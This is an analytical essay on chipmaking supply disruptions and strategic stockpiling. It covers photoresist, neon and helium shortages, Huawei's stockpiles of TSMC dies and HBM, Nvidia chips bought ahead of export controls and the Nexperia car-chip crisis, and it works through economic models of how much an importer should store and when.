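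Korean fabs could get around the restrictions on photoresist because Japanese companies also made it abroad. Wccftech's *Japan Stalls Vital Chemical Exports To South Korean Chipmakers* mentions Tokyo Ohka's plant in South Korea and JSR's in Belgium. Such plants would help less in an embargo that bound the companies wherever they produced. Japan also soon eased the restrictions. Shilov (2019), in *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*, reported that by December it was again granting bulk licences, covering three years' supply. Japan lifted the remaining restrictions in 2023.

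A brief supply scare can permanently change where companies buy. Goodman, Kim and VerWey, staff of the US International Trade Commission, argue in *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* that the dispute gave Korean chipmakers a reason to rely less on Japan throughout their supply chain. A country that embargoed photoresist would likewise give its customers a reason to rely less on it, but developing a replacement would take them two years, and no photoresist stockpile would last that long.

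### Ukrainian neon, 2022

DUV lithography depends on neon, which makes up more than 95 percent of the gas in its lasers. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified roughly half of the world's chip-grade neon. Both stopped within weeks of the invasion.

Large chipmakers had around two months' stock and smaller ones often had less. With half the supply gone, two months' stock would last about four months. That was enough time for other producers to increase output, though prices rose several-fold. No large chipmaker reported losing much production.

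Neon prices had jumped after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, so laser makers had already reduced the amount each laser used. New supply also developed fairly quickly, because neon is a by-product of the plants that separate air to provide oxygen for steelmaking. China, which has the world's largest steel industry, supplied much of the replacement. The Korean steelmaker POSCO had also begun producing neon shortly before the war, and by October 2022 SK Hynix was getting about 40 percent of its neon from domestic sources.

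### Helium since February 2026

The helium shortage that began on 28 February 2026 was larger and has lasted longer. Iranian strikes hit Ras Laffan, the gas complex where Qatar produced a third of the world's helium, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz blocked exports. A consultant cited by Tom's Hardware says chipmakers can store about six weeks' worth of helium.

South Korea had been getting 64.7 percent of its imported helium from Qatar. With no replacement for that supply, a six-week stock would have lasted just over nine weeks (6/0.647), until early May. Taiwan was more exposed. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) put Qatar's share of Taiwan's rare-gas imports at nearly 88 percent in 2025.

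RANE's *How the Iran War Is Choking the World's Helium Flow* (2026) warned in May of sporadic helium shortages and rationing by July. In June, Kara's *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility* (2026) said that East Asian fabs had almost used up their 60-to-90-day helium reserves and would have to ration strictly within three months.

The fabs have coped much better than that. Hutcheson's *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update* found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production after ten weeks. By November about 30 percent of world helium supply was still missing, but a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any plant shutting down. Reuters' *Helium Shipment Disruption Begins Impacting Chip Production* (2026) did report in March that the shortage had begun to affect some production, and one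 of the three suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, restricted its deliveries.

New helium suppliers seem to have made the biggest difference in South Korea. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) reported the switch to American helium in July. SETN's *美將氦氣列為關鍵材料 恐收緊出口！台灣「1技術」免驚* puts the American share of Taiwan's imports at nearly 60 percent for the first half of 2026. TSMC also recovers 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses, so it had much less to replace than its imports from Qatar suggest.

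Chipmakers could also afford to outbid other users. *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* (Aris, 2026) cites an estimate by the rating agency Fitch that helium accounts for only about 0.5 to 1 percent of their production costs. If the price doubled, total costs would rise by no more than 1 percent. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, expected the shortage to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point. Gas suppliers also tend to put chipmakers first when they ration.

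In 2026 about 70 percent of the world's helium was still for sale, almost three times what chipmaking needed even if it used a quarter of normal world supply. An embargoed country could not outbid other buyers for helium from suppliers that refused to serve it. Suppliers outside the embargo might also keep their helium at home during a shortage. Russia imposed temporary export controls in April, and China banned exports in July, according to Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears of a prolonged Middle East*.

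### What would run short in China

China's weakest point is immersion photoresist. Chinese firms supply less than 1 percent of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026). If they supplied 1 percent, their output would extend a six-month stock by about two days. China reportedly aims to make 40 percent of its own photoresist in 2026, but that target covers all types, not just immersion photoresist.

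The domestic share is much higher for simpler grades of photoresist. Huxiu's *日本，不敢断供光刻胶* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, puts it at more than 30 percent for the oldest types and more than 15 percent for those used with 248-nanometre light. It argues that a Japanese cut-off would raise costs without stopping the industry, partly because China could buy from South Korea. That might be true if Japan acted alone, but if South Korea joined, the advanced lines would have very few other sources.

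Nobody has tested this. Rumours of a Japanese ban spread in November 2025 and again in July 2026, when some posts claimed that Chinese fabs had only one to two months' stock left. Huxiu checked the customs data and found steady imports from Japan, totalling more than 8,900 tonnes in the first five months of 2026. The data do not list immersion photoresist separately, so they can't rule out a restriction on it alone, but sources at SMIC and Hua Hong told China Daily that there was no ban.

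The only reported loss of output is poorly documented. According to a columnist in Asia Times, SMIC's "efficiency" fell by 20 percent in 2021 when the Japanese company Shin-Etsu paused deliveries. TrendForce gives the same figure, citing another newspaper. Neither explains what the 20 percent measures or how long the fall lasted.

For AI chips alone, photoresist quality is a bigger obstacle than quantity. The 26,000 wafers for this year's Ascend 950s require about 4,200 litres of photoresist, or roughly four tonnes, if each wafer needs 80 coats of 2 millilitres. The Chinese company Nata Opto-electronic has a production line that could make 50 tonnes a year of the general type that includes immersion photoresist, though it has sold little. A few tonnes would also be far easier to smuggle than enough for the whole industry.

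Chinese fabs may be able to use domestic photoresist for more advanced chips than it is rated for. Xuzhou B&C, another Chinese maker, says its immersion products suit 28-nanometre chips and can also work for 14-nanometre ones. With multipatterning, each exposure prints coarser lines than the finished chip contains, so a fab might be able to use these resists for some 7-nanometre layers, though yield would probably suffer. The company's chairman expects mass production of China's most important advanced photoresists to take another five years, which suggests that fabs would need this workaround for a long time.

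Other materials are less urgent. *China reshapes helium supply chain as semiconductor demand rises, import risks persist* (Li, 2026) reports that China still imports much of its helium. The country can make only about 1.2 million cubic metres of the purest grade a year, equal to one week of Qatar's former output. But Russia is a major producer and would be unlikely to join an American-led embargo. China is also preparing a reserve, according to *China moves to build helium reserve* (DIGITIMES, 2026), and its companies are developing systems that recover up to 98 percent of the gas.

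China even discourages some imports. Fortune (2026) reported that in September China began to demand deposits of up to 99.2 percent on Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that fabs use to form silicon films. It probably would not have done this if its fabs had no other source.

### What would run short in the United States

The United States produces more helium than any other country, about 81 million cubic metres a year, and Intel and Micron get most of theirs from American sources. The country also has leading makers of slurries, polishing pads and seals. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) reports that helium producers will now have access to more federal financing.

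Photoresist is also a weakness for the United States if Japan joins the embargo. Three Japanese companies hold about 90 percent of the EUV photoresist market, according to Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era*. TSMC's Arizona fab needs this photoresist to make AI chips. The United States has some protection because DuPont's former electronics business makes photoresist, and the government could take over the American plants of several Japanese firms, but those plants would still need ingredients from Japan.

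China could also withhold raw materials. It mines about four-fifths of the world's tungsten, which fabs deposit from a gas to form tiny metal connections. Its controls on rare earths would affect new machines more than daily production. When China tightened those controls in 2025, ASML's finance chief said the company had enough materials for "the next couple of months", according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML is prepared for China's rare-earth export controls*.

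For now, the lack of domestic high-bandwidth memory and packaging would probably stop American production of AI chips before any of these materials ran out.

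## Chips, dies and memory stockpiled before controls

Finished chips keep much longer than photoresist, so a company that expects an embargo can store them for years. Huawei has done this twice, first with processors for its phones and then with parts for its Ascend AI chips. Both stocks lasted about two years. The phone processors lasted that long only because Huawei's sales collapsed, while the AI parts supported rising production until they were nearly gone. By contrast, some carmakers cut production about three weeks after losing a supplier of ordinary chips in October 2025.

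### Huawei's phone chips

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC could still make the company's Kirin phone processors. A year later the United States extended the ban to foreign firms that used American equipment, including TSMC. The new rule gave TSMC 120 days to finish outstanding orders, according to Fortune (2020). Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, said that Huawei's chipmakers had accepted orders only until 15 May 2020, according to ITPro's *US sanctions force Huawei to halt smartphone chip production*. Production stopped on 15 September, 16 months after the listing.

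Huawei bought heavily during those months. The table gives figures in billions of yuan from Huawei's *Annual Report 2019*, *Annual Report 2020* and *Annual Report 2021*.

| Year | Raw materials at year-end | Finished goods at year-end | All inventories at year-end | Cost of goods sold during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 35 | 26 | 95 | 376 |
| 2019 | 59 | 52 | 165 | 457 |
| 2020 | 89 | 34 | 167 | 460 |
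| 2021 | 92 | 31 | 161 | 251 |

Huawei's total inventories rose by three-quarters in 2019 and hardly changed in 2020. But in 2020 the company held more raw materials, a category that would include bought-in chips, and fewer finished products.

At its 2020 rate of sales, Huawei would have used up 89 billion yuan of materials in about ten weeks. Yet in March 2021 its rotating chairman, Ken Hu, said the company had stockpiled enough chips for two years (Cha, *Event on the 31st*). Both could be true if Huawei stored mainly the parts it could not replace. If those parts made up a tenth of its costs, or 46 billion yuan a year, and it had stored nothing else, 89 billion yuan of them would have lasted 23 months. The real stock must have included other materials, so two years was probably optimistic for the company as a whole.

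It was certainly optimistic for phones. An analyst at the market research firm Counterpoint Research estimated in Fortune (2021) that Huawei's chip stockpile would run out by the end of June 2021. The table below gives Counterpoint's later figures for the share of the world's smartphone processors that came from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary. The 16 percent and 0.4 percent are from Tech Wire Asia's *Huawei has ran out of chips for smartphones*, and the figures for the quarters between them are from Gizmochina.

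| Quarter | HiSilicon's share of smartphone processors |
|---|---|
| April–June 2020 | 16% |
| April–June 2021 | 3% |
| July–September 2021 | 2% |
| October–December 2021 | 1% |
| January–March 2022 | 1% |
| April–June 2022 | 0.4% |
| July–September 2022 | 0% |

These figures give a rough estimate of the stock's size. The shares from April 2021 onwards add up to 7.4 percentage points, less than half of HiSilicon's share in its peak quarter. The chips used in the last 15 months of the stockpile would therefore have lasted about six weeks at the peak rate. If the share fell steadily between mid-2020 and mid-2021, the whole stock after the cut-off equalled a little over four months of peak sales.

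Huawei's chip stockpile would have lasted about four months at normal sales, or two years if the company sold very few phones. Its shipments fell from 240 million phones in 2019 to roughly 190 million in 2020 and 35 million in 2021. Part of the fall came from Huawei's sale of its Honor phone brand in November 2020, which was meant to let Honor buy foreign chips again, according to Asia Times.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Huawei has finally depleted its stockpile of advanced chips for smartphones* (2022), Counterpoint used sales data and conversations with distributors to infer that Huawei's stock was exhausted. Huawei may therefore have kept some chips for other products. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* describes a teardown of a computer that went on sale in late 2023. TSMC made its processor, which was packaged in week 35 of 2020, about three weeks before the deadline. The chip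 had apparently spent three years in storage and still worked.

SMIC's 7-nanometre replacement processor reached customers in August 2023, almost three years after TSMC stopped production for Huawei and about a year after the Kirin stock ran out. In the meantime, Huawei sold phones with American processors from Qualcomm, which the United States licensed only without 5G. Huawei's total revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, but it survived on its other businesses and the limited chips it could still buy.

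Much of what Huawei had stored turned out to be useless. In 2020 it wrote down 11.3 billion yuan of inventories, including parts that it might no longer be able to use. It set aside another 11.2 billion yuan for losses on contracts that it could not cancel, for parts that it might not be able to use either. Together these charges equalled about a third of its net profit that year. The value of a stockpile is also a poor indicator of how long production can continue. At the end of 2021 Huawei still had raw materials worth 92 billion yuan, but it had almost run out of phone processors.

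### TSMC dies and Korean memory

Huawei's AI chip stockpile consisted of unassembled parts: logic dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), mainly from Samsung. Huawei bought the memory before the United States restricted it, but buying the dies was already illegal. According to Epoch AI, Huawei spent about $500 million on 7-nanometre TSMC wafers in 2024, using an intermediary called Sophgo to get around the controls.

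Estimates of the number of dies range from just over 2 million, in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, to more than 2.9 million, according to Patel and colleagues. As a rough check, the $500 million price would have bought 50,000 wafers if TSMC charged $10,000 each. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of 665 square millimetres, and 63 percent of them would work at the defect density assumed earlier for TSMC's Arizona fab. That gives about 2.5 million working dies, in the middle of the range.

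Chinese buyers had months of warning about the HBM rule, news of which leaked in August 2024. The United States announced the rule on 2 December and gave suppliers until 31 December to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung, and that 7 million arrived in the last month. If Huawei lost one package in five during assembly, as Epoch AI assumes, those 7 million stacks would be enough for 700,000 Ascend 910Cs, nearly as many AI chips as Huawei shipped in 2025.

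### How much of Huawei's 2025 output came from the stockpile

Most of the roughly 800,000 Ascend chips that Huawei shipped in 2025 contained dies from the TSMC stockpile, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found TSMC dies and Korean memory, but a teardown covers too few chips to show what share of the shipments contained stockpiled dies.

The production figures support the claim. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. A 910C needs two dies and the older 910B needs one, so the total was about 1.46 million dies. 3DTested cites a JP Morgan forecast that Chinese fabs would supply Huawei with 600,000 to 650,000 dies of similar size that year. Even if Huawei used all of them, at least 55 percent of the dies in its finished chips must have come from TSMC. The share would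 be about 64 percent after allowing for dies ruined during packaging.

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make many more dies than JP Morgan expected, which would reduce TSMC's share. But both agree that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the TSMC dies.

### Dies without memory

As with other AI chips, the scarcer component limits production. If D is the number of good dies and H the number of HBM stacks, the number of 910Cs Huawei can build is

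min(D/2, H/8),

before packaging losses. The table shows what each stock was worth.

| Stock | Amount | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies, high estimate | 2.9 million | 1.45 million 910Cs |
| TSMC dies, low estimate | 2 million | 1 million |
| All HBM bought by Chinese firms | 13 million stacks | 1.63 million |
| HBM if Huawei got 80 percent, as Epoch AI assumes | 10.4 million stacks | 1.3 million |

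The stocks of dies and HBM matched fairly well, with dies the scarcer of the two on the low estimate of die numbers. But SMIC kept making more dies, while China produced very little HBM in 2025, so HBM became the tighter limit over time.

Suppose Huawei had started with 2.9 million dies and 10.4 million HBM stacks and built a million 910Cs a year. It would have needed 2 million dies a year, including 650,000 from Chinese fabs, so the stored dies would have lasted

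2.9 / (2 − 0.65) ≈ 2.1 years.

It would also have needed 8 million HBM stacks a year. With no new supply, its 10.4 million stacks would have lasted 1.3 years, and production would then have stopped with about 1.1 million TSMC dies left over. An extra million stacks would have kept production going for another six and a half weeks, but extra dies would not have extended it.

Patel and colleagues calculate that Huawei could have made about 1.18 million Ascend chips in 2025 with enough memory for every die, 370,000 more than it shipped.

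A stockpile can keep an existing product in production for years but may be no help with its successor, because the stored parts may not fit the new chip. Most of the stored Samsung memory was 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM2E, an older type. Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT takes four stacks, which are 24 gigabytes each in the smaller version of the chip. Huawei could therefore use the old stacks only by continuing to make the 910C.

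### What is left in late 2026

Epoch AI's assumptions make it possible to follow the memory from purchase to use.

| | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Bought by Chinese firms before the controls | 13 million |
| Huawei's share | 10.4 million |
| Used in late 2024 and 2025 | 7.6 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

With a fifth of packages failing, each finished 910C takes ten memory stacks on average, so the remaining stock was enough for 280,000 chips. Epoch AI raises this to 430,000 because it thinks Huawei also used smuggled memory in 2025, saving some of its own. That adjustment is speculative because it depends on unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, which analysts attribute to smuggling, and on an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte.

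Huawei's stockpiles of TSMC dies and foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have probably run out or nearly run out. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses the last of the memory during 2026. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the dies to run out within nine months, and in April 2026 the American Enterprise Institute wrote that Huawei was running out of them. However, nobody outside Huawei has published a count, and earlier forecasts were somewhat too pessimistic. Patel and colleagues had expected a shortage of foreign HBM to limit production by the end of 2025, but Huawei seems to have had enough left at that point for several more months.

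The stockpiled memory lasted Huawei about two years from the start of the HBM controls. Unlike the phone chips, it covered a period of growth, from 507,000 Ascends in 2024 to an expected 1.5 million in 2026. Huawei used the time to design the Ascend 950PR, which doesn't use HBM. Slower memory let Huawei keep using its logic dies, though Patel and colleagues had dismissed it as unsuitable for running leading models on a large scale.

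Exhausting the stockpile will still hurt Huawei, because chips that use stockpiled or smuggled HBM account for about 43 percent of the computing power it is expected to produce in 2026.

### Nvidia chips bought ahead of the rules

Chinese internet companies stockpiled finished AI chips rather than parts. In October 2022, the United States banned sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which met the new limits because they exchanged data with other chips more slowly. In November 2022, Baidu told investors it already had enough advanced chips for the near term.

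The companies then ordered the permitted models before the United States could ban those too. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of chips. About $1 billion was for 100,000 A800s due that year, and the other $4 billion was for chips due in 2024. The United States banned both models in October 2023, before Nvidia could deliver the 2024 chips, so that $4 billion order added nothing to the companies' stockpiles.

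Tencent said in November 2023 that it had enough chips to develop its Hunyuan AI model for at least a couple more generations. Baidu said it could keep improving its Ernie model for one or two years.

The same thing happened with the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2023 rule. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025. In April the United States began requiring a licence to export the chip to China. Nvidia said it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the change, and could not ship another $2.5 billion.

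Tencent said in May 2025 that it had enough high-end chips to train a few more generations of models. By November it was spending less on equipment than it had planned, because it could not get enough AI chips.

These statements are hard to compare with how long Huawei's stockpile would last, because Huawei uses up a processor with every phone it sells, while an AI chip stays in the data centre and can train one model after another. Tencent would still have its chips after "a few more generations", so it probably meant that it could build competitive models for that long before it needed more computing power. It was also speaking to investors, which gave it a reason to sound confident.

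AI chips in storage lose much of their relative value as newer ones arrive. An A800 has a little under a third of an H100's rated speed, so 100,000 A800s equal about 32,000 H100s. That was a large purchase in 2023, but it is less than 2 percent of the 2 million H100-equivalents China had at the end of 2025. A company therefore gains more by installing chips immediately than by storing them, except for the few it needs as spares.

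Some of the computing power Chinese companies use is outside China. Patel and colleagues report that ByteDance rents Nvidia's Blackwell chips from Oracle and Google in other countries. These rentals have helped the company avoid a shortage so far, but foreign governments could end them on the first day of an embargo.

### Carmakers and Nexperia

Few companies normally hold reserves as large as Huawei's. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, makes cheap, simple parts, such as diodes and transistors, that are used throughout a car. It has 5 percent of the market for such parts in cars, according to Caixin Global (2025). The Dutch government took control of Nexperia at the end of September 2025, and on 4 October China banned exports from the company's Chinese plants.

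On 16 October, Bloomberg's *Carmakers Push to Secure Chips as China Trade Spat Escalates* (2025) reported that carmakers could face stoppages within a month. They had increased their stocks after the pandemic chip shortages, but some might need months to switch suppliers.

The first cuts came on 27 October, 23 days after the ban, when Honda halved production at its factory in Ontario. It stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, the next day. *Honda halts Mexico car production amid chip supply disputes* (Saha, 2025) reported that Honda had no firm date for restarting the Celaya plant. On 29 October the main lobby group for European carmakers warned that factories in Europe could stop within days (Transport Topics, 2025).

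Other companies had slightly more time. Nissan said it had enough chips until the first week of November, about a month after the ban, and a Brazilian official said some local factories could keep running for two to three weeks, according to *China Block on Nexperia Chip Shipments Hobble Global Carmakers*. Mercedes-Benz said it was covered for the short term. These differences suggest that how long companies in the same industry can keep running varies considerably with what they happened to have in stock.

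The carmakers had the same matching problem as Huawei. They had engines, bodies and far more advanced chips, but could not finish a car without a part worth a few cents. They could have stored a year's supply fairly cheaply if they had known which part would run short.

Nexperia's Chinese plants package about 70 percent of the company's chips but depend on wafers from Europe, which Nexperia's Dutch management stopped sending in late October. Caixin Global reported that the plants' supply could run out in one to two months. China began to allow some exports again in November, so most carmakers avoided a long shutdown.

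## How much to stockpile, and when an importer should start

A year's supply of Nexperia's chips would have cost a carmaker little, but no company or country can stockpile everything it might lack, and an embargo may never come. How much to stockpile depends on how likely an embargo is, how much the importer would suffer without the item, and what it costs to hold. An importer should therefore use its AI chips rather than store them, and should stock spare parts for its chipmaking machines years ahead, even if an embargo seems unlikely.

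### What economists learned from oil

Much of the theory dates from the years after the 1973 oil embargo, when the United States was planning a national oil reserve. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1977), in *Stockpiling Strategies and Cartel Prices*, asked how a reserve would change the price a cartel charges. In their simplest model there are two periods, and consumers buy K − ap units in each, where p is the price and K and a are constants. The importing government buys S extra units in the first period and releases them in the second. The cartel then faces less demand, and its most profitable second-period price is

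p₂ = (K − S) / 2a.

Without the stockpile, the second-period price would be K/2a, so the stockpile lowers it by the fraction S/K. The cartel anticipates this and charges more in the first period. With interest at 5 percent, the first-period price rises by 3.4 percent and the second-period price falls by 27.6 percent. The government stores a little over half of what consumers would normally buy in one period. Consumers gain 7.7 percent and the cartel gains 6 percent, because the lower second-period price lets people buy more.

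No private trader would hold this stockpile, since it means buying at a high price and selling for about 30 percent less. Each country also has a reason to let others do the stockpiling, because the lower price helps every importer. Two equal importers acting separately would store less than 60 percent as much as a single large one.

The price result applies poorly to chips because Nichols and Zeckhauser assume a supplier that maximizes profit. A government that withholds chips to slow a rival's AI deliberately gives up profit.

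*The foreign dependence question* (Tolley and Wilman, 1977) considers importers whose producers and consumers both face costs of adjusting to a cut-off. If adjusting quickly is expensive, a country may do better to depend less on imports beforehand, even though this costs more in normal years. A fab accepts this kind of cost when it spends two years testing a second supplier's photoresist.

*Embargo Threats and the Management of Emergency Reserves* (Bergstrom, Loury and Persson, 1985) examines how large a reserve to hold against an embargo that may come at any time, and how fast to use it. *Optimal management of strategic reserves of nonrenewable natural resources* (Bahel, 2011) also lets the importer pay for research into a substitute, and shows that the incentive to find one grows as the reserve runs down. Huawei's design of an AI chip without HBM fits that pattern.

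Besides stockpiling, an importer can prepare by keeping standby factories or supporting domestic production. *Uncertainty, Risk Aversion, and Optimal Defense Against Interruptions in Supply* (McGuire 2006) compares the three approaches and finds that the best mix depends on how risk-averse the country is.

### Recent work on trade under threat

Newer papers treat an embargo as a threat that one government uses to get something from another. *Power and Resilience* (Kooi, 2024) argues that preparation is valuable even if the threat is never carried out, because a country that would lose less in a conflict has to concede less to avoid one. A company that builds a fab or stores parts isn't paid for this bargaining power, so private firms prepare too little. Kooi proposes subsidising the capital goods whose prices would rise most in a conflict. In a simulation where trade between the United States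 and Taiwan collapses, extra investment is most valuable in semiconductors.

In *Strategic Resilience*, Becko and O'Connor study a small country facing a larger trading partner and find that what the small country should subsidise depends on how far the two countries' aims differ.

*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (Kranz, 2026) proposes a way to guarantee a minimum of domestic production. Importers would surrender a certificate for each unit they bring in, and exporters would earn one for each unit they sell abroad. A country that wanted to make at least 40 percent of what it consumes would issue extra certificates for the other 60 percent, so imports could never exceed exports by more than that amount. The guarantee holds only if the country can make the product without foreign help. China cannot yet do this for immersion photoresist, nor can the United States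 for HBM, so both need stocks until they can.

### The holding rule

Suppose an importer buys one more unit of something and holds it for a year. Let H be the cost of holding it, which includes interest, storage and any loss of value. Let p be the chance that an embargo begins during the year, and V the extra amount the unit would be worth in the shortage. Storing the unit pays if

pV > H.

The value of an extra unit during an embargo (V) falls as the stock grows, because the first units cover the most urgent needs. The importer should stop buying when V multiplied by the chance of an embargo (p) has fallen to the cost of holding the unit (H). A unit is worth storing only if p is at least H/V.

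A similar comparison shows how fast to use the stock once an embargo has begun. Let q be the chance that it ends within a year, r the interest rate and C the normal price. If the last unit used this year is worth W₁ and a unit saved for next year would be worth W₂ in a continuing embargo, the importer should save units until

(1 + r)W₁ = (1 − q)W₂ + qC.

If r is 5 percent, W₁ is ten times the normal price, and the embargo has a 10 percent chance of ending, W₂ should be about 11.6 times the normal price, so the importer spreads its stock fairly evenly. If the chance is 50 percent, W₂ should be 20 times the normal price. An importer that expects a short embargo should therefore use its stock quickly and accept a much worse shortage if the embargo continues.

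These formulas suit oil, which keeps well in storage and is used up when burned. They fit AI chips less well, because a chip loses value every year even in storage, but at least nine in ten still work after a year of use.

### An AI chip left idle for two years

Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and there is a 20 percent chance that an embargo begins within two years. If new chips become 30 percent more cost-effective each year, this one will be worth 30,000/1.3², or about $17,800, after two years without an embargo. The owner loses that $12,200 in value and about $3,100 in interest at 5 percent, so H is roughly $15,300. Buying and storing the chip is therefore better than not buying it if an embargo would raise its value by more than 15,300/0.2, or about $77,000.

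That could well happen. An H100 rents for about $18,400 a year, so a little over four years of doubled rents would be enough.

But the owner could also run the chip. At the rental price used earlier, it would earn $17,400 after electricity in the first year and, if rents fall as new chips improve, about $13,200 in the second. An owner who stores the chip gives up this $30,600 for little benefit, because a chip running in a data centre will probably still work when the embargo begins. Even if 9 percent of running chips fail each year, storage raises the chance of having a working chip after two years by only 17 percentage points. To make up for the lost earnings, an embargo would have to raise the chip's value by about $800,000, or 27 times its purchase price. If the chip earned only half as much, the embargo would still have to raise its value by about $360,000.

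So an importer that fears an embargo should buy extra AI chips early and install them quickly, because running chips are the best reserve. The exception is a country that can get chips faster than it can find electricity for them. It can't run the extra chips yet, so the $77,000 comparison applies, and storing them may be sensible.

For stockpiling, HBM and logic dies fall somewhere between AI chips and spare parts. They do no computing until they are packaged into a finished chip, so an importer with enough to keep its packaging lines busy loses no computing power by storing the rest. But they lose value when designs change, as Huawei's older memory did.

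### A cheap part for an expensive machine

Suppose a lithography machine cost $60 million and its output is worth $10 million a year to the fab. It contains a $20,000 part, perhaps a cable assembly or a sensor, that nobody in the country can make. Keeping a spare costs 10 percent of the part's price, or $2,000, a year in interest, storage and slow deterioration. The chance of an embargo is 10 percent a year, close to the figure used for the chip.

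If the part has a 10 percent chance of failing during the first year of an embargo, and the machine would then stand idle for a year, a spare is worth

0.10 × 0.10 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

a year, or 50 times what it costs to hold. The fab should store it even if it expects an embargo only once in 500 years.

The importer must also decide how many spares to store. Suppose the fab has 100 such machines and the part fails ten times in a typical year, with the number varying at random. The tenth spare is useful only if there are at least ten failures, the eleventh only if there are at least eleven, and so on.

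| Spare | Chance of needing it in an embargo year | Expected benefit per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 54% | $542,000 | $2,000 |
| 15th | 8% | $83,000 | $2,000 |
| 20th | 0.3% | $3,500 | $2,000 |
| 21st | 0.2% | $1,600 | $2,000 |

The fab should hold 20 spare parts, twice as many as it expects to use in a year of embargo. They would cost $400,000, and the machines that use them are worth $6 billion. A longer embargo would justify holding more.

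The fab should also stock parts that rarely fail. It should keep two of another $20,000 part even if the whole fleet needs one only once in ten years. A machine contains many kinds of part, and the fab can't know which will fail, so it gains more from keeping a few of almost every part than from a large stock of the ones it replaces most often. The carmakers were caught short of diodes in this way. Benigno makes a similar point about whole economies in *Tariffs as National Security Tools*, where some goods matter far more than their share of spending suggests.

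The rule does not justify storing every part. A $10 million lens would cost $1 million a year to hold, which is as much as it could save even if a lens in use were certain to fail. Expensive modules are worth storing only if they fail often or if the machine's output becomes much more valuable in an embargo, as it probably would for the few machines that print AI chips.

Photoresist can be worth stockpiling even though its shelf life limits how much a fab can hold. A fab that always uses its oldest bottles first can keep several months' supply and throw away almost none of it, so its holding cost is mostly interest and refrigeration.

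### When to start buying

An importer can't wait until an embargo looks likely, because stocks take time to build. If deliveries are b times normal use, a stock that will last T years takes

T / (b − 1)

years to accumulate. Three years' worth of parts takes six years to build if the fab orders 50 percent more than it uses, and three years if it orders twice as much. To do it within the 150 days' notice in the MATCH Act, the fab would need deliveries at about eight times the normal rate, which a specialist supplier probably could not provide.

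Chinese firms seem to have drawn the same conclusion. In October 2026, Benchmark.pl's *Chińczycy rzucili się na sprzęt Holendrów. Chcą zrobić zapasy na 3 lata* reported that they were buying chipmaking machines in bulk before they lost access, aiming to stockpile three years' worth. Fabs don't use up machines the way they use up parts, so three years' worth presumably means enough for three years of expansion. Buying on that scale would be a sharp change from the second quarter, when China bought much less.

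Cheap, durable parts pass the holding rule even when the risk of embargo is very low, so a fab should start storing them as soon as it buys the machine. It can wait to stockpile photoresist, because any bought more than a year before it is needed will be unusable.

### How suppliers respond to a growing stockpile

So far the chance of an embargo has been a fixed number. In reality, a supplier country that sees its rival stocking up may decide to act before the stock gets any larger. If a purchase raises the chance of an embargo by Δp, and an embargo would cost the importer L in total, the rule becomes

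pV > H + Δp · L.

With L at $50 billion, a purchase that raises the chance by a tenth of a percentage point has a hidden cost of $50 million, far more than the price of the 20 spare parts. Spare parts have an advantage because a somewhat larger order looks like ordinary maintenance, whereas ASML's reports to shareholders include its machine sales to China.

This seems to have happened in 2022. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* gives two reasons why the United States imposed its controls before its allies agreed to theirs. Chinese companies were already buying machines as fast as they could, and the United States wanted to show its allies that it would bear costs itself before asking them to.

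A large enough reserve could deter an embargo. Ahn (2007), in *The U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve and Cartel Deterrence*, modelled a United States that answers any cut in OPEC's oil output by releasing oil from its reserve, which lowers the price and punishes OPEC. If the reserve is large enough, OPEC does better not to cut output at all. The threat works because OPEC wants revenue. China could not punish the Dutch government by using its own spare parts, but it could hold enough of them to make an embargo seem pointless for several years. The importer is probably most at risk during the build-up, when the supplier can see the stock growing but an embargo would still hurt.

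The supplier has a problem too, because any warning it gives leads the importer to buy early. Che's *Tech war* reported in early 2023 that some of China's largest chipmakers were rushing to buy machines, spare parts and materials before the United States, Japan and the Netherlands could agree on controls. Japanese firms kept filling the orders while they waited for the new rules. Over 2023 and 2024, China bought about 100 more immersion machines than it would have at its 2022 rate. These extra machines would make up about a third of a fleet of 300, although some were for fabs China would have built anyway.

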